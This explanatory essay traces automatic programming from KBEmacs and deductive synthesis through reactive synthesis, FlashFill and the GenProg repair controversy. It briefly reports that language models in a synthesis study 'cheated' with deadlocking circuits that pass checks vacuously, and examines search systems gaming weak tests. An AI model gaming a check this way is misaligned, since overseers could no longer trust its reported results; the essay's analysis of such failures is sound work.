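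For KBEmacs, the team had about 34,500 lines of code from a printout of January 1985, kept by Kent Pitman, one of the three researchers and a member of the original project. The printout opens with the results of a self-test from December 1984, in which KBEmacs passed three sequences of commands, HASH, SQRT and SUMLIST, and failed another three, BUCKET, DELETE and MEMQ. The team replayed only SQRT, whose fourteen commands build the square-root program and a variant with an extra input. Both programs worked and matched those of 1984. The team has not run the other five sequences, so it doesn't know whether the revived system would fail BUCKET, DELETE and MEMQ as the original did. It also left out the Ada part, so it could not repeat the repair-report demonstration.

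Claude Code, a coding agent (a language model that edits code, runs it and reacts to the results), did most of the programming. It debugged both systems until their output matched the historical record. For KBEmacs, it also had to build a substitute for the old MIT machines' software, which it debugged only against SQRT. The match is good evidence that the surviving code can do what its makers reported, but weak evidence of how KBEmacs would have handled programs not chosen as demonstrations.

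### Why KBEmacs went no further

Waters wrote that KBEmacs had "only a few dozen cliches" and that a practical tool would need "many hundreds". Someone had to write each one, and *Programming Cliches and Cliche Extraction* (Cyphers, 1982) proposed a technique that would let programmers add cliches to the library without knowing how the system worked internally. Adding a cliche was harder than saving a piece of code, because a cliche is often not a complete piece of code and someone has to express it as a plan.

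Nobody found out whether many hundreds of cliches would have been enough. PECOS had about four hundred rules and still covered only elementary work in one area. Its rules were smaller than cliches, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Waters's estimate still seems optimistic for a tool meant to help with programs of all kinds.

The plans also caused trouble because KBEmacs had to translate between them and program text. Waters reported that well over half of the work on KBEmacs went into the analyzer and the coder, which did this translation, and Waters (1991) still saw the translation as the system's drawback. KBEmacs was also too slow and fragile for everyday use. The project's researchers stopped developing it and moved on to related problems, such as helping people write requirements.

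Simon had reached a similar view of his own approach by 1984. He called the systems that programmed by searching for a series of operators "almost toy systems", and thought they needed extensive knowledge of programming as well as a method of search.

### Rich and Waters's six myths

Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who worked together on the Programmer's Apprentice, published "Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects" in 1988. Their *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992) set out six myths behind what they called the cocktail party description of the field. In that description, a user who knows only their own business writes a brief requirement, and a system with only programming knowledge turns it into an efficient program, for any subject and without human help.

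The part of their argument that has held up worst is the claim that no system could yet serve end users, work in every field and be fully automatic. They thought such a system would have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no hint that artificial intelligence was close to this. Designers therefore had to give up one of the three features. Compilers needed a programmer to write their input, the Pennsylvania file-conversion processor did only one job, and KBEmacs needed a programmer to make the decisions. Language models have removed much of this obstacle. People who can't program now ask in English for small programs on all sorts of subjects, and often get ones that work. For large or risky systems, people still give up full automation. Shrager and colleagues directed their agent's work and checked its results against the historical sources, even though their project put nobody in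 danger.

Rich and Waters were right that a system for end users needs to know about the user's field. Their example was a company that wants new accounting software. A manager makes a vague request, an accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement, a systems analyst turns that into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never has to deal directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting. Balzer, Greenfeld and colleagues had designed a system to acquire such knowledge by questioning the user (*Domain-Independent Automatic Programming*, 1974). Language models also need this knowledge, and they get most of it from the text they train on.

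It is also still a myth that requirements can be complete. Rich and Waters gave the example of a cash machine. A simple requirement says that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount. A complete one would also have to cover every screen and response time, and every error that the customer, the machine, the bank's computer or the communication lines could make. Even their short English description of a function that reads an octal number (one written in base 8) left open whether the number could have a minus sign, and what to do if it was too big for the computer to store. A better generator can fill such gaps with better guesses, but Rich and Waters thought it should also show users its assumptions so that they could correct them.

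For the same reason, people shouldn't expect to write a requirement and then generate the program without further discussion. Users find out what they want by trying early versions, and they change their minds later. This applies to programs people build with language models as much as it did to TEDIUM's screens.

Rich and Waters argued that programming will not disappear, and their argument is strong for software that people keep. They pointed out that spreadsheets let people manage without a programmer, but many of those people became programmers of a sort because they had to debug and maintain complicated spreadsheets. A long set of instructions to a language model needs the same care if a business depends on it. The argument is weaker for a program that someone requests, uses once and throws away, because nobody has to maintain it.

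They also predicted that large programming projects would survive, because people would use any gain in productivity to attempt even bigger systems. This seems likely, but some jobs may need fewer people. The agent spent about six hours of machine time reviving the two systems, though it started from existing code and from sources that people had spent much longer finding.

### From stored cliches to learned weights

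Shrager and colleagues loosely describe a language model as a vast implicit library of cliches. Nobody has to write the entries, so language models solved the shortage of cliches that had held KBEmacs back. But training spreads what the model learns across its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so nobody can look up the entry for successive approximation.

The team could trace the trouble with J3 to one rule about which description to try first, and they could see why removing a description would fix it. KBEmacs's explanation of its square-root program was similarly informative, because it came from the same plan as the code. A language model can also explain its code, often more helpfully, but the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the program. A model's faults are also harder to correct. An engineer could repair a single KBEmacs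 cliche, but training a model further to remove one fault can change what it does elsewhere.

Being readable did not make the older systems more reliable, and KBEmacs failed half of its self-test. People can still read the code that a language model writes and inspect the ordinary compilers and test programs that a coding agent runs. Shrager and colleagues accept that working code may be enough for practical purposes, but argue that understanding programming takes more. For software that controls something like the relief valve, the loss also matters in practice. A safety engineer could in principle have reviewed KBEmacs's few dozen cliches once and relied on that review whenever a program used them. A language model has no such list, so the engineer has to check each program it writes.

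## Programs derived from logical specifications

In the late 1960s, researchers began building generators that prove a theorem and extract a program from the proof. The proof also shows that the program meets its specification, so a safety engineer would not need to check this for each generated program.

The user writes a specification in logic, stating which inputs are legal and what condition the output must satisfy. The generator then tries to prove that every legal input has an output satisfying the condition. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the output. An example of a proof that isn't constructive is that two people in any group of 367 must share a birthday because there are only 366 possible dates. This doesn't show how to find the two people. In a constructive proof, the method of finding the output becomes the program, as Manna and Waldinger (1992)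 explain in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*.

In *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, Green (1969) extended resolution, a mechanical rule for combining two logical statements into a third. This let his program QA3 construct an object with the required properties as well as answer yes or no. *PROW* (Waldinger and Lee, 1969) described a system that worked out an algorithm by theorem proving and then wrote it in Lisp. Waldinger and Lee claimed that the system's programs were free from logical errors and did not need debugging.

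### The larger of two numbers

A specification for finding the larger of two numbers, x and y, could read:

    for all x and y, there is a z such that
        z >= x  and  z >= y  and  (z = x or z = y)

The proof has to supply a value for z. The last condition leaves only two candidates, so it tries each of them:

| Step | Still to prove | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The whole condition | z |
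| Put x in place of z | x ≥ y | x |
| Put y in place of z | y ≥ x | y |
| Combine the two cases | Nothing | if x ≥ y then x, otherwise y |

If z is x, then x ≥ x and x = x are true, so only x ≥ y is left to prove. The last step uses the fact that at least one of x ≥ y and y ≥ x holds for any two numbers. This splits the proof into two cases, and the split becomes the "if" in the program. Manna and Waldinger made this a general rule in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978). When a step combines two goals that each have an output, the statement that separates the goals becomes the test that chooses between their outputs.

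Suppose the specification omits the last condition and requires only that z be at least x and at least y. If the inputs are never negative, x + y satisfies this specification. It is at least x because y is not negative, and at least y because x is not negative. The proof is shorter than before because it has no cases to split, and the program just adds the numbers.

If the pressure tank had two sensors, the valve's program might be meant to act on the higher reading but return 9 for readings of 5 and 4 bar. The valve would then open even though the tank was well below its 8 bar limit. The proof contains no mistake, but anyone who ran the program on these readings would see that something was wrong.

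Waldinger and Lee's claim that nobody would have to debug such programs is therefore too strong. Manna and Waldinger wrote more carefully in 1985 that further testing is unnecessary "if the specification reflects our intentions correctly". Even this claim assumes that the prover, the facts it starts from and the compiler are correct.

### Division by induction

Most programs also need to repeat steps, and the earliest systems had trouble with this because resolution had no convenient way to express mathematical induction. Manna and Waldinger's *Toward Automatic Program Synthesis* (1971) illustrated the general method with recursive and iterative programs for numbers, lists and trees. Their 1978 report includes induction among its rules of proof and uses whole-number division as its main example.

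The inputs are i, which is zero or more, and j, which is more than zero. The program has to find the quotient y such that i = y·j + z, for some remainder z that is at least 0 and less than j. The derivation goes like this:

1. Try y = 0. The remainder z is then i itself, which is allowed if i is less than j. In that case the output is 0.
2. Otherwise, write y as w + 1. The equation becomes i − j = w·j + z, which is the original problem with i − j in place of i.
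3. Induction allows the proof to assume that the program already works for smaller inputs. Since j is more than zero, i − j is smaller than i, so the program can call itself to find w. The output is that result plus 1.
4. Combine the two cases.

The finished program is:

    div(i, j) = if i < j then 0, otherwise div(i - j, j) + 1

To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, reaches 2 and returns 3. The proof also shows that the program stops, because i gets smaller with every call as long as j is more than zero. A programmer who wrote the same formula and forgot that condition would have a program that never finishes when j is 0, whereas the proof would fail at step 3 without it.

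The program is correct but can be very slow. It needs over 333 million subtractions to divide a billion by 3, and the specification does not rule this out. Manna and Waldinger recognized a similar problem when they used the method to rewrite existing programs. The method could not ensure that the new version was faster unless someone added criteria for efficiency. In their 1985 work, they derived programs, including some for division, that use binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where the answer can lie.

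Finding the proof was the harder problem. The 1978 report says that no implementation existed, and it leaves out how a machine would choose which rule to apply next. Manna and Waldinger did have a working system, DEDALUS, which they describe in *Synthesis* (1979). It turned specifications into Lisp-like programs using over a hundred rules, but it needed separate mechanisms for conditionals and recursion, which the 1978 method got from the proof itself. In *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm*, Manna and Waldinger (1981) derived unification, the matching procedure that theorem provers rely on. It is a serious algorithm, but experts already understood it very well. An early proposal from the research institute SRI, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called the performance of the first theorem-proving generators "unimpressive" compared with a human's.

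### Church's problem

The division program receives its inputs, returns an answer and stops, but the relief valve's controller has to keep reading the sensor and sending signals for as long as the tank is in use. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method to construct systems like the controller. Given a specification that relates an endless sequence of inputs to an endless sequence of outputs, the method should produce a circuit that satisfies it or determine that none exists. Researchers now call this reactive synthesis.

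According to *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007), Robert McNaughton first saw that the problem can be treated as a game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, such as whether the pressure is high, and the controller then chooses the outputs. The game never ends, and the controller wins if the whole sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A controller is correct exactly when it follows a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing outputs that wins whatever the environment does.

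Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969. They proved that one side always has a winning strategy, and that an algorithm can determine which side and construct a winning strategy that needs only a finite number of memory states. An engineer can build such a strategy as a circuit. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) explains that their proof depended on an earlier result by McNaughton about automata, simple machines that read the record of play step by step and track whether it satisfies the specification. McNaughton had shown how to convert an automaton that may have several possible next states into a deterministic one, which always has exactly one.

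*Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) observes that researchers then concentrated on finite-state systems and paid much less attention to infinite-state ones. A finite-state specification for the tank would normally use a yes-or-no signal called "high" instead of the pressure itself. Somebody has to set the limit for "high" before synthesis starts, so the tool can't check it.

### Temporal logic and realizability

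Büchi and Landweber's algorithm was far too slow for practical use, partly because of the very expressive logic in which users had to write specifications. In 1977 Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science as a way of describing how programs behave over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Meaning | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is true at every step | G (high → open): whenever the pressure is high, the valve is open |
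| F p | p is true now or at some later step | F (not high): the pressure will at some point not be high |
| X p | p is true at the next step | X open: the valve is open at the next step |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen | open U (not high): the valve stays open until the pressure is no longer high |

Combining the first two gives GF p, which means that p is true again and again, forever.

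In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesizing a controller from an LTL formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, which is 256 when n is 3 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. Pnueli (2006) explained in *Synthesis of Designs* that translating the formula into an automaton can make it exponentially larger, and that making the automaton deterministic can do the same again. No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time for every formula, but many useful formulas are much easier.

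A specification is realizable if the controller has a winning strategy. Some specifications are not, even though they contain no contradiction. The plant's manager might want the valve to open just before the pressure gets high, and not at any other time:

    G (open ⇔ X high)

This means that the valve is open now exactly when the pressure will be high at the next step. A controller could satisfy the formula for a while by luck, but the environment moves after it and can always violate the formula by keeping the pressure low when the valve is open and raising it when the valve is shut. Pnueli wrote that a similar specification "requires clairvoyance". A synthesis tool would report the valve specification as unrealizable, and the manager would have to ask for something else, such as opening the valve when the pressure starts to rise quickly.

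A small slip can make an easy specification impossible to satisfy. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives the example G (r ⇔ X g), where r is a request from the environment and g is the controller's grant. The controller should grant each request at the next step and never grant otherwise, so it only has to remember whether there was a request at the previous step. But the paper's formal definition swaps the two signals, giving r to the controller and g to the environment. The controller would then have to predict what the environment will do next, which no controller can do. A human reader would understand what was meant from the sentence that follows. A synthesis tool would use the definition as written and report that the specification is unrealizable. It would give no such warning about the missing condition in the maximum example, because that specification is realizable.

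### GR(1)

One way to avoid the double exponential is to restrict what the specification can say. The most widely used restriction is generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) writes its central formula in this form:

    (GF a1 and ... and GF an)  →  (GF g1 and ... and GF gm)

If each assumption about the environment, a1 to an, comes true again and again, then each of the controller's goals, g1 to gm, must also come true again and again. The specification also defines the game by giving the starting conditions and the moves that the environment and the controller may make.

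With this form, the tool doesn't have to turn an arbitrary formula into a deterministic automaton. It can work directly on sets of game positions, using three nested loops. The outer loop removes positions from which the controller can't keep meeting all its goals. The middle loop works backwards from the next goal, adding positions from which the controller can force progress towards it. The inner loop adds positions where the controller can wait because the environment hasn't yet fulfilled one of the assumptions.

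*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that the time this takes grows with the square of the size of the game. That is a big improvement, but the game can still be large. A specification with 20 yes-or-no signals can have about a million combinations, and each extra signal doubles the number.

Researchers have used GR(1) to build robot controllers, including some for search and rescue (*Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2013). These controllers choose the robot's next action, and other software works the motors. *INPROVF* (2025) describes a tool that can write part of the specification automatically, including obvious facts such as that one object can't be in two places at once, so the user only has to describe the task. Majumdar and colleagues' example is tiny, with two robots in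 a maze of six cells and so only 30 ways to place them.

### A robot that blocks the other robot

The maze has two rows of three cells, and the only way between the rows is through the two middle cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The other robot belongs to the environment and could block it by staying in a middle cell forever. The specification therefore assumes that the other robot will keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it always leaves the middle cells eventually.

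A sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has passed through the middle before going. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, it produced a different strategy. If the other robot goes up to the top row, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot stays in the middle passage instead. In either case, the other robot can no longer keep visiting both its corners, as the specification assumes it will. The controlled robot only has to reach its goals if that assumption is true, so it satisfies the specification without ever visiting the upper left corner.

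The algorithm's inner loop makes this possible. It counts waiting as success while an assumption remains unfulfilled, whether the environment fails to act or the controller has blocked it.

Majumdar and colleagues propose an additional requirement called non-conflictingness. At every point in the game, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its recurring assumptions. The robot can no longer park in the lower left corner forever, because the other robot would then have no way to fulfil its assumption. Enforcing this takes a fourth nested loop but hardly affects the worst-case time. With d loops, the time grows as the size of the game to the power of d/2, rounded up, so it is quadratic for both three and four loops. Designers can't get the same effect by adding another GR(1) formula, because the requirement depends on how else the game could have gone, and a formula describes only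 a single record of play.

Other researchers had suggested similar repairs. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) defines an assumption-preserving system as one that never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. Cooperative synthesis first looks for a controller that ensures both the assumptions and the goals, and accepts a weaker guarantee if none exists. In obliging games, the controller must meet its goals even if the environment doesn't fulfil the assumptions, and must leave the environment free to fulfil them. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this makes the game harder to win, so the tool will find a controller in fewer cases. Their own requirement seems the best fit for the maze, since the robot needs some cooperation from its neighbour and shouldn't be required to succeed without it.

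### Assumptions that are wrong

None of these repairs ensures that the assumptions are true. If the other robot breaks down in the middle passage, the controlled robot may wait forever and still satisfy its specification. According to the account of search-and-rescue controllers, a controller is in general under no restrictions if the environment violates the assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* notes that GR(1) games are a little stricter, because the controller must keep its safety guarantees, which say what must never happen, for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions.

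An engineer can also make an impossible specification realizable by assuming too much. The clairvoyant valve becomes easy to build if the specification assumes that the pressure will never be high. The synthesized controller can then keep the valve shut forever and still provably meet the specification. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that people may choose assumptions to make a controller possible rather than to describe the environment accurately.

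That paper proposes changing the specification when the environment does something unexpected. The system adds the new behaviour to the assumptions and, if no controller can then meet the guarantees, weakens them until one can. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes repairs for robots already at work. It divides the safety assumptions into those about the effects of the robot's own skills, which a repair may change, and "hard" ones, which it may not. Guarantees need the same sensible protection. If a repair weakened "the valve opens whenever the pressure is high" to "the valve usually opens", the new controller would meet the new specification but might not protect the tank.

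### What the tools can solve

Synthesis tools have competed in an annual contest, SYNTCOMP, since 2014. The first contest had five tools and covered only safety specifications (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015, *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*). In 2016 the organizers added a track for full LTL (*The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)*, 2016).

One of the LTL problems from 2025 is a completion detector for 27 clients. It must send a signal only after every client has reported that it is finished, and then start again. The specification and the core of a good solution are each about a dozen lines long. But the circuit needs one bit of memory per client, so it has about 134 million possible states, and a tool that lists them one by one has a huge amount of work to do.

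The tool SemML 2.0 builds only part of the automaton, checks whether that part is enough to decide who wins, and builds more if it isn't. A machine-learning model guides where it explores next, and bad guidance slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong. Křetínský and colleagues tested it on 1,585 problems from the 2025 competition. Every tool they tried solved 924 of these in under ten seconds, and none could solve 128 of them within half an hour, so only about 530 problems separated the tools.

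In May 2026, *Natural Synthesis* reported better results from general-purpose language models. The language model writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware design language, and a model checker examines all its possible runs. If a run breaks the specification, the language model receives that run and tries to repair the circuit. If no controller can meet the specification, the language model must write a strategy for the environment, which the model checker also checks.

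| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, winner of the 2025 competition | 1,297 of 1,586 |
| SemML 2.0, circuit synthesis | 1,375 of 1,585 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with two rounds of repair | 1,355 of 1,586 |
| GPT-5.5, first answer | 1,392 of 1,586 |
| GPT-5.5 with two rounds of repair | 1,467 of 1,586 |

GPT-5.5's lead over conventional tools is probably smaller than the table suggests. Křetínský and colleagues allowed half an hour per problem, while the competition allowed an hour, according to *Natural Synthesis*, and ltlsynt solved only 1,213 problems in their circuit test. SemML 2.0 might therefore have done better under competition conditions. The language models also ran on different hardware. They may have seen some of the problems in training, since the problems are public, although the researchers removed names and comments that could give hints. Of the 1,392 problems that GPT-5.5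 solved at the first attempt, 752 were specifications that no controller can meet, so solving them did not produce a controller.

The guarantee in these experiments comes from the model checker, since the language model sometimes writes faulty circuits. The check must also rule out programs that satisfy a formula by doing nothing. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) had to guard against models "cheating" with solutions that deadlock, reaching a point where no further step is possible. An LTL formula describes endless runs, so a system with no endless runs can pass every requirement on such runs, much as the robot passed by making its assumption false.

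Tools for tasks that eventually end use their own version of the logic and have their own tests. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) compared five such tools on 3,380 problems, but 3,200 of these were randomly generated, so the results are weak evidence of how the tools perform on specifications that engineers write.

*Natural Synthesis* reports that industry has made only limited use of reactive synthesis, and attributes this to the technique's reputation for extreme complexity and to a lack of tools that can handle systems of industrial size. Writing the formulas is also difficult, so the paper's method lets users describe a circuit in English. The language model can write Verilog directly, or it can first write a formal specification for the designer to inspect. The second route is safer because the designer may notice a missing condition before the tool proves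 that a program satisfies the specification.

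## Programs found by search from examples and tests

Most people who need a program can't write a specification in logic, but they can usually give examples of what they want. A sales assistant who needs the surnames from a column of full names can type "Lopez" next to "Maria Lopez". Examples are also easier to get right, because each covers a single case that the user can work out by hand, while a specification must cover every case.

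The drawback is that many programs fit the same examples. If a program must return 4 when the input is 2, it might double the input, square it, add 2 or always return 4. A second example, 6 for an input of 3, leaves only doubling from this list. But a program that doubles 2 and 3 and returns 0 for every other number also fits both examples. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) accordingly defines synthesis from examples as generating a program from an incomplete specification. The generator has to find programs that fit the examples and then choose one by some criterion.

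### Summers's Lisp programs and genetic programming

In 1977 Phillip Summers published a method for constructing Lisp programs from a few examples. Suppose the user wants a program that puts each item of a list into a list of its own:

     gives
    (A)    gives  ((A))
    (A B)  gives  ((A) (B))

The method writes an expression for each example that builds the output from pieces of the input, and then compares the expressions. Here, each output consists of the first item in its own list, followed by the output for the rest of the input. The method assumes that this pattern continues for longer lists and turns it into a program that calls itself:

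    f(list) = if list is empty then,
              otherwise (first item) in front of f(rest of list)

Manna and Waldinger's division program also calls itself on a smaller input, but their proof covered every legal input, while Summers's method extrapolates from two or three examples. The method works only for programs that rearrange a list without examining its values, so it can't produce a sorting program.

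Genetic programming, which John Koza developed in the early 1990s, works for many more kinds of programs. It starts with a population of random programs and gives each one a fitness score, such as the number of examples it gets right. The programs with the best scores go into the next generation, with random changes (mutation) and exchanges of parts between pairs (crossover), and the process repeats until a program scores high enough. The method needs only a way to run programs and score them, but a high score does not directly measure how a program handles inputs that were not used in scoring.

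### Sketch and the search for counterexamples

One remedy is to look for the inputs on which a program fails. Armando Solar-Lezama's Sketch, developed in the 2000s, lets a programmer write most of a program, leave holes in it and state what the finished program must do. KBEmacs also had holes, but the programmer filled them. Sketch fills them by search, in a loop that researchers call counterexample-guided synthesis:

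1. Propose values for the holes that work on all the test inputs collected so far. If there are none, report that the sketch has no solution.
2. Have a checker look for an input on which the resulting program fails.
3. If the checker finds one, add it to the test inputs and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, return the program.

For example, a programmer might want to replace x + x with x * h and leave the number h as a hole. If the search starts with the single test x = 0, it could go like this:

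| Round | Test inputs | Proposed h | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 | 0 | Fails at x = 1, where x + x is 2 but x * h is 0 |
| 2 | x = 0 and x = 1 | 2 | No failing input |

The first test, x = 0, rules out no value of h because 0 + 0 equals 0 * h whatever h is. A generator with only this test could have accepted h = 0 or h = 17. The test x = 1 rules out every value except 2, and 2 works for every x. Each counterexample eliminates at least the current candidate and often many others, so the search may need only a few tests even when there are millions of candidates.

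How reliable the resulting program is depends on the checker. Sketch's checker examines inputs only up to a size limit, so a program that passes could still fail on a larger one. The checker also needs a complete specification of correct behavior, which here is the original expression x + x. The language models in *Natural Synthesis* repaired circuits in a similar loop, using a logical specification and a model checker. Someone who has typed only a few examples has no such specification, so they have to check the program themselves.

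### FlashFill and the unusual row

Microsoft added FlashFill to Excel in 2013, based on a method that its researcher Sumit Gulwani had published in 2011. The user types one or two results in a new column, and FlashFill finds a program that produces them and fills in the remaining rows. Each program joins pieces of text, which are either constants or parts of the row cut at positions such as "after the last space". This language is small enough that the method can find a huge number of programs that fit the user's examples and store them compactly, since many share the same parts.

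The method then ranks the programs. Gulwani's ranking favours simple ones, for instance those that join fewer pieces, and it favours positions defined by a pattern over positions counted in characters. Later researchers at Microsoft trained the ranking on tasks with known answers. The following invented table shows why it matters. All five programs fit the first row:

| Program | Maria Lopez | Wei Chen | Juan Carlos Ortega | John Smith Jr. |
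|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Lopez" | Lopez | Lopez | Lopez | Lopez |
| Last five characters | Lopez | Chen, with a space before it | rtega | h Jr. |
| Second word | Lopez | Chen | Carlos | Smith |
| All after the first space | Lopez | Chen | Carlos Ortega | Smith Jr. |
| Last word | Lopez | Chen | Ortega | Jr. |

A sensible ranking puts the first two programs low, and a second example, "Chen", eliminates them, but the other three still fit. None of the five programs gets every row right. Even taking the last word, which may seem the best choice, gives "Jr." for John Smith. If only a few of 5,000 customers have unusual names, the user may look at the first screen of results, see nothing wrong and accept the whole column. The wrong cells contain ordinary text, with no error message.

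If the user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes another example and the search runs again. Gulwani also proposed highlighting rows where the programs that fit the examples give different results. This would direct the user to Ortega and Smith, but it would miss a row that says "Ortega, Juan", because the three remaining programs all return "Juan".

### GenProg's 55 repairs

Automatic program repair starts with a program that has a bug and uses a test suite in place of the user's examples. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass. GenProg, a system for repairing C programs, uses genetic programming to search for a patch, a set of edits that makes every test pass.

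Each edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces one statement with another. GenProg concentrates on statements that the failing test runs and the passing tests don't. It scores each patch by the tests that the patched program passes, giving double weight to tests that the original program failed. To save time, it uses a random tenth of the other tests for most scoring, and runs the whole suite only on the patches that do best.

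In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. For each defect they ran ten searches in parallel, with 40 patches per generation and at most ten generations. They reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the defects. The 105 attempts cost $403 in total for rented computer time, or $7.32 per repair.

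The researchers who tested GenProg compared two of its patches with the developers' own fixes and found that the patches had the same effect as the fixes. But they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches that GenProg produced when they let every search run to the end, and they warned that developers would have to check candidate patches before using them. The figure of 55 therefore counted patches that GenProg's testing set-up had accepted.

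### Qi and colleagues' re-examination

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT (2015) checked the published patches from GenProg and two related systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. The related systems were RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches. The group applied the patches, ran the patched programs on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then analysed each patch that passed, compared its behaviour with the developers' fix and, if the patch was wrong, wrote a new test to expose the fault.

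| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's loss came from patches that gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs, but that the testing set-up had accepted. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, the usual signal for success, and did not check the image. For PHP, a programming language for websites, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. If a patch broke PHP so badly that the script crashed, the set-up would count the crash as a pass.

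Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single command that leaves a function or ends the program early. Suppose the program for the pressure tank wrongly opens the relief valve at 5 bar. The test suite checks that the valve stays shut at 5 bar, but has no test above 8 bar. If a patch deletes the statement that opens the valve, the program passes every test even though the tank has lost its protection.

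Some real patches were almost as bad. In libtiff, a check for numbers too large for the computer to store was faulty. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. The patches for gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress non-empty files. In both cases, the tests exposed a fault in the feature but didn't require the feature to work.

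Qi and colleagues built Kali, a generator that can only remove functionality, to test whether these systems were doing more than deleting code. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems. Deleting code is occasionally the right repair, as in one of GenProg's two successes, where the developers had also removed the faulty code.

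The group also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and with tests that exposed its earlier mistakes. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After the group added tests that exposed these too, it produced no patches. One reason may be that GenProg could rarely build the right code, since it could only delete or copy whole statements. The scoring also gave the search little guidance, because most defects had only one failing test and a patch that was nearly right scored no better than the original program.

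The MIT group had developed competing repair systems, so it had an interest in the result. But it published its analyses and new tests for others to check, and a separate study had similar results. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs in Java programs, and found that only 8 of the 42 passing patches it analysed were undoubtedly correct. The earlier benchmark of 105 defects used to test GenProg was also harder than it looked, because 36 of the defects were deliberate changes in what the program did. For those, GenProg would have had to guess a new feature from the tests.

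### Replies and later repair systems

GenProg's developers have since accepted much of the criticism. Weimer, Nguyen and Le Goues (2019) titled a talk on the subject *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe tests as partial specifications and use the term overfitting for patches that pass the tests but don't meet the full requirement. Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2018) call a patch that passes the tests "test-suite adequate" rather than correct.

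The 2025 article also argues that researchers are now too strict when they require a patch to match the developers' fix. One GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, removed a faulty loop, which limited certain tags to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. The argument is fair for that patch, but it does little to defend the 55 repairs, because Qi and colleagues had a failing test for every patch they rejected.

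Le Goues and colleagues make a better case for deletion as an emergency measure. In an earlier experiment, they had GenProg repair a web server's copy of PHP that was open to remote attack. One patch closed the hole but stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. Losing a rarely used function can be better than leaving a server open to attack overnight with nobody there to fix it. However, users may later need the function even if past requests rarely used it, so someone should still replace the patch.

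Later systems found more correct repairs by using information that the tests don't contain. SPR searches a larger and better chosen set of edits, which includes correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. For 12 of these, the first patch to pass the tests was correct. Prophet learned which patches tend to be right from a large collection of changes made by human programmers, and it uses this to rank its candidates, much as FlashFill ranks programs. It repaired 14 of the defects correctly. ClearView, which predates the 2012 GenProg study, also used more than tests. It learned rules that held during a program's normal runs and enforced them when an attack broke one. In a trial against a hostile team, it blocked attacks on 9 of 10 security holes in Firefox, and at least 4 of the 9 patches were fully correct.

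Prophet's score of 14 is seven times GenProg's but only 13% of the benchmark. Companies including Facebook and Bloomberg have nevertheless used automatic repair. A patch that is too unreliable to install without review can still be useful as a suggestion. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved programmers' chances of fixing a bug, while overfitted suggestions reduced those chances by a smaller amount.

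### A search optimizes the check it is given

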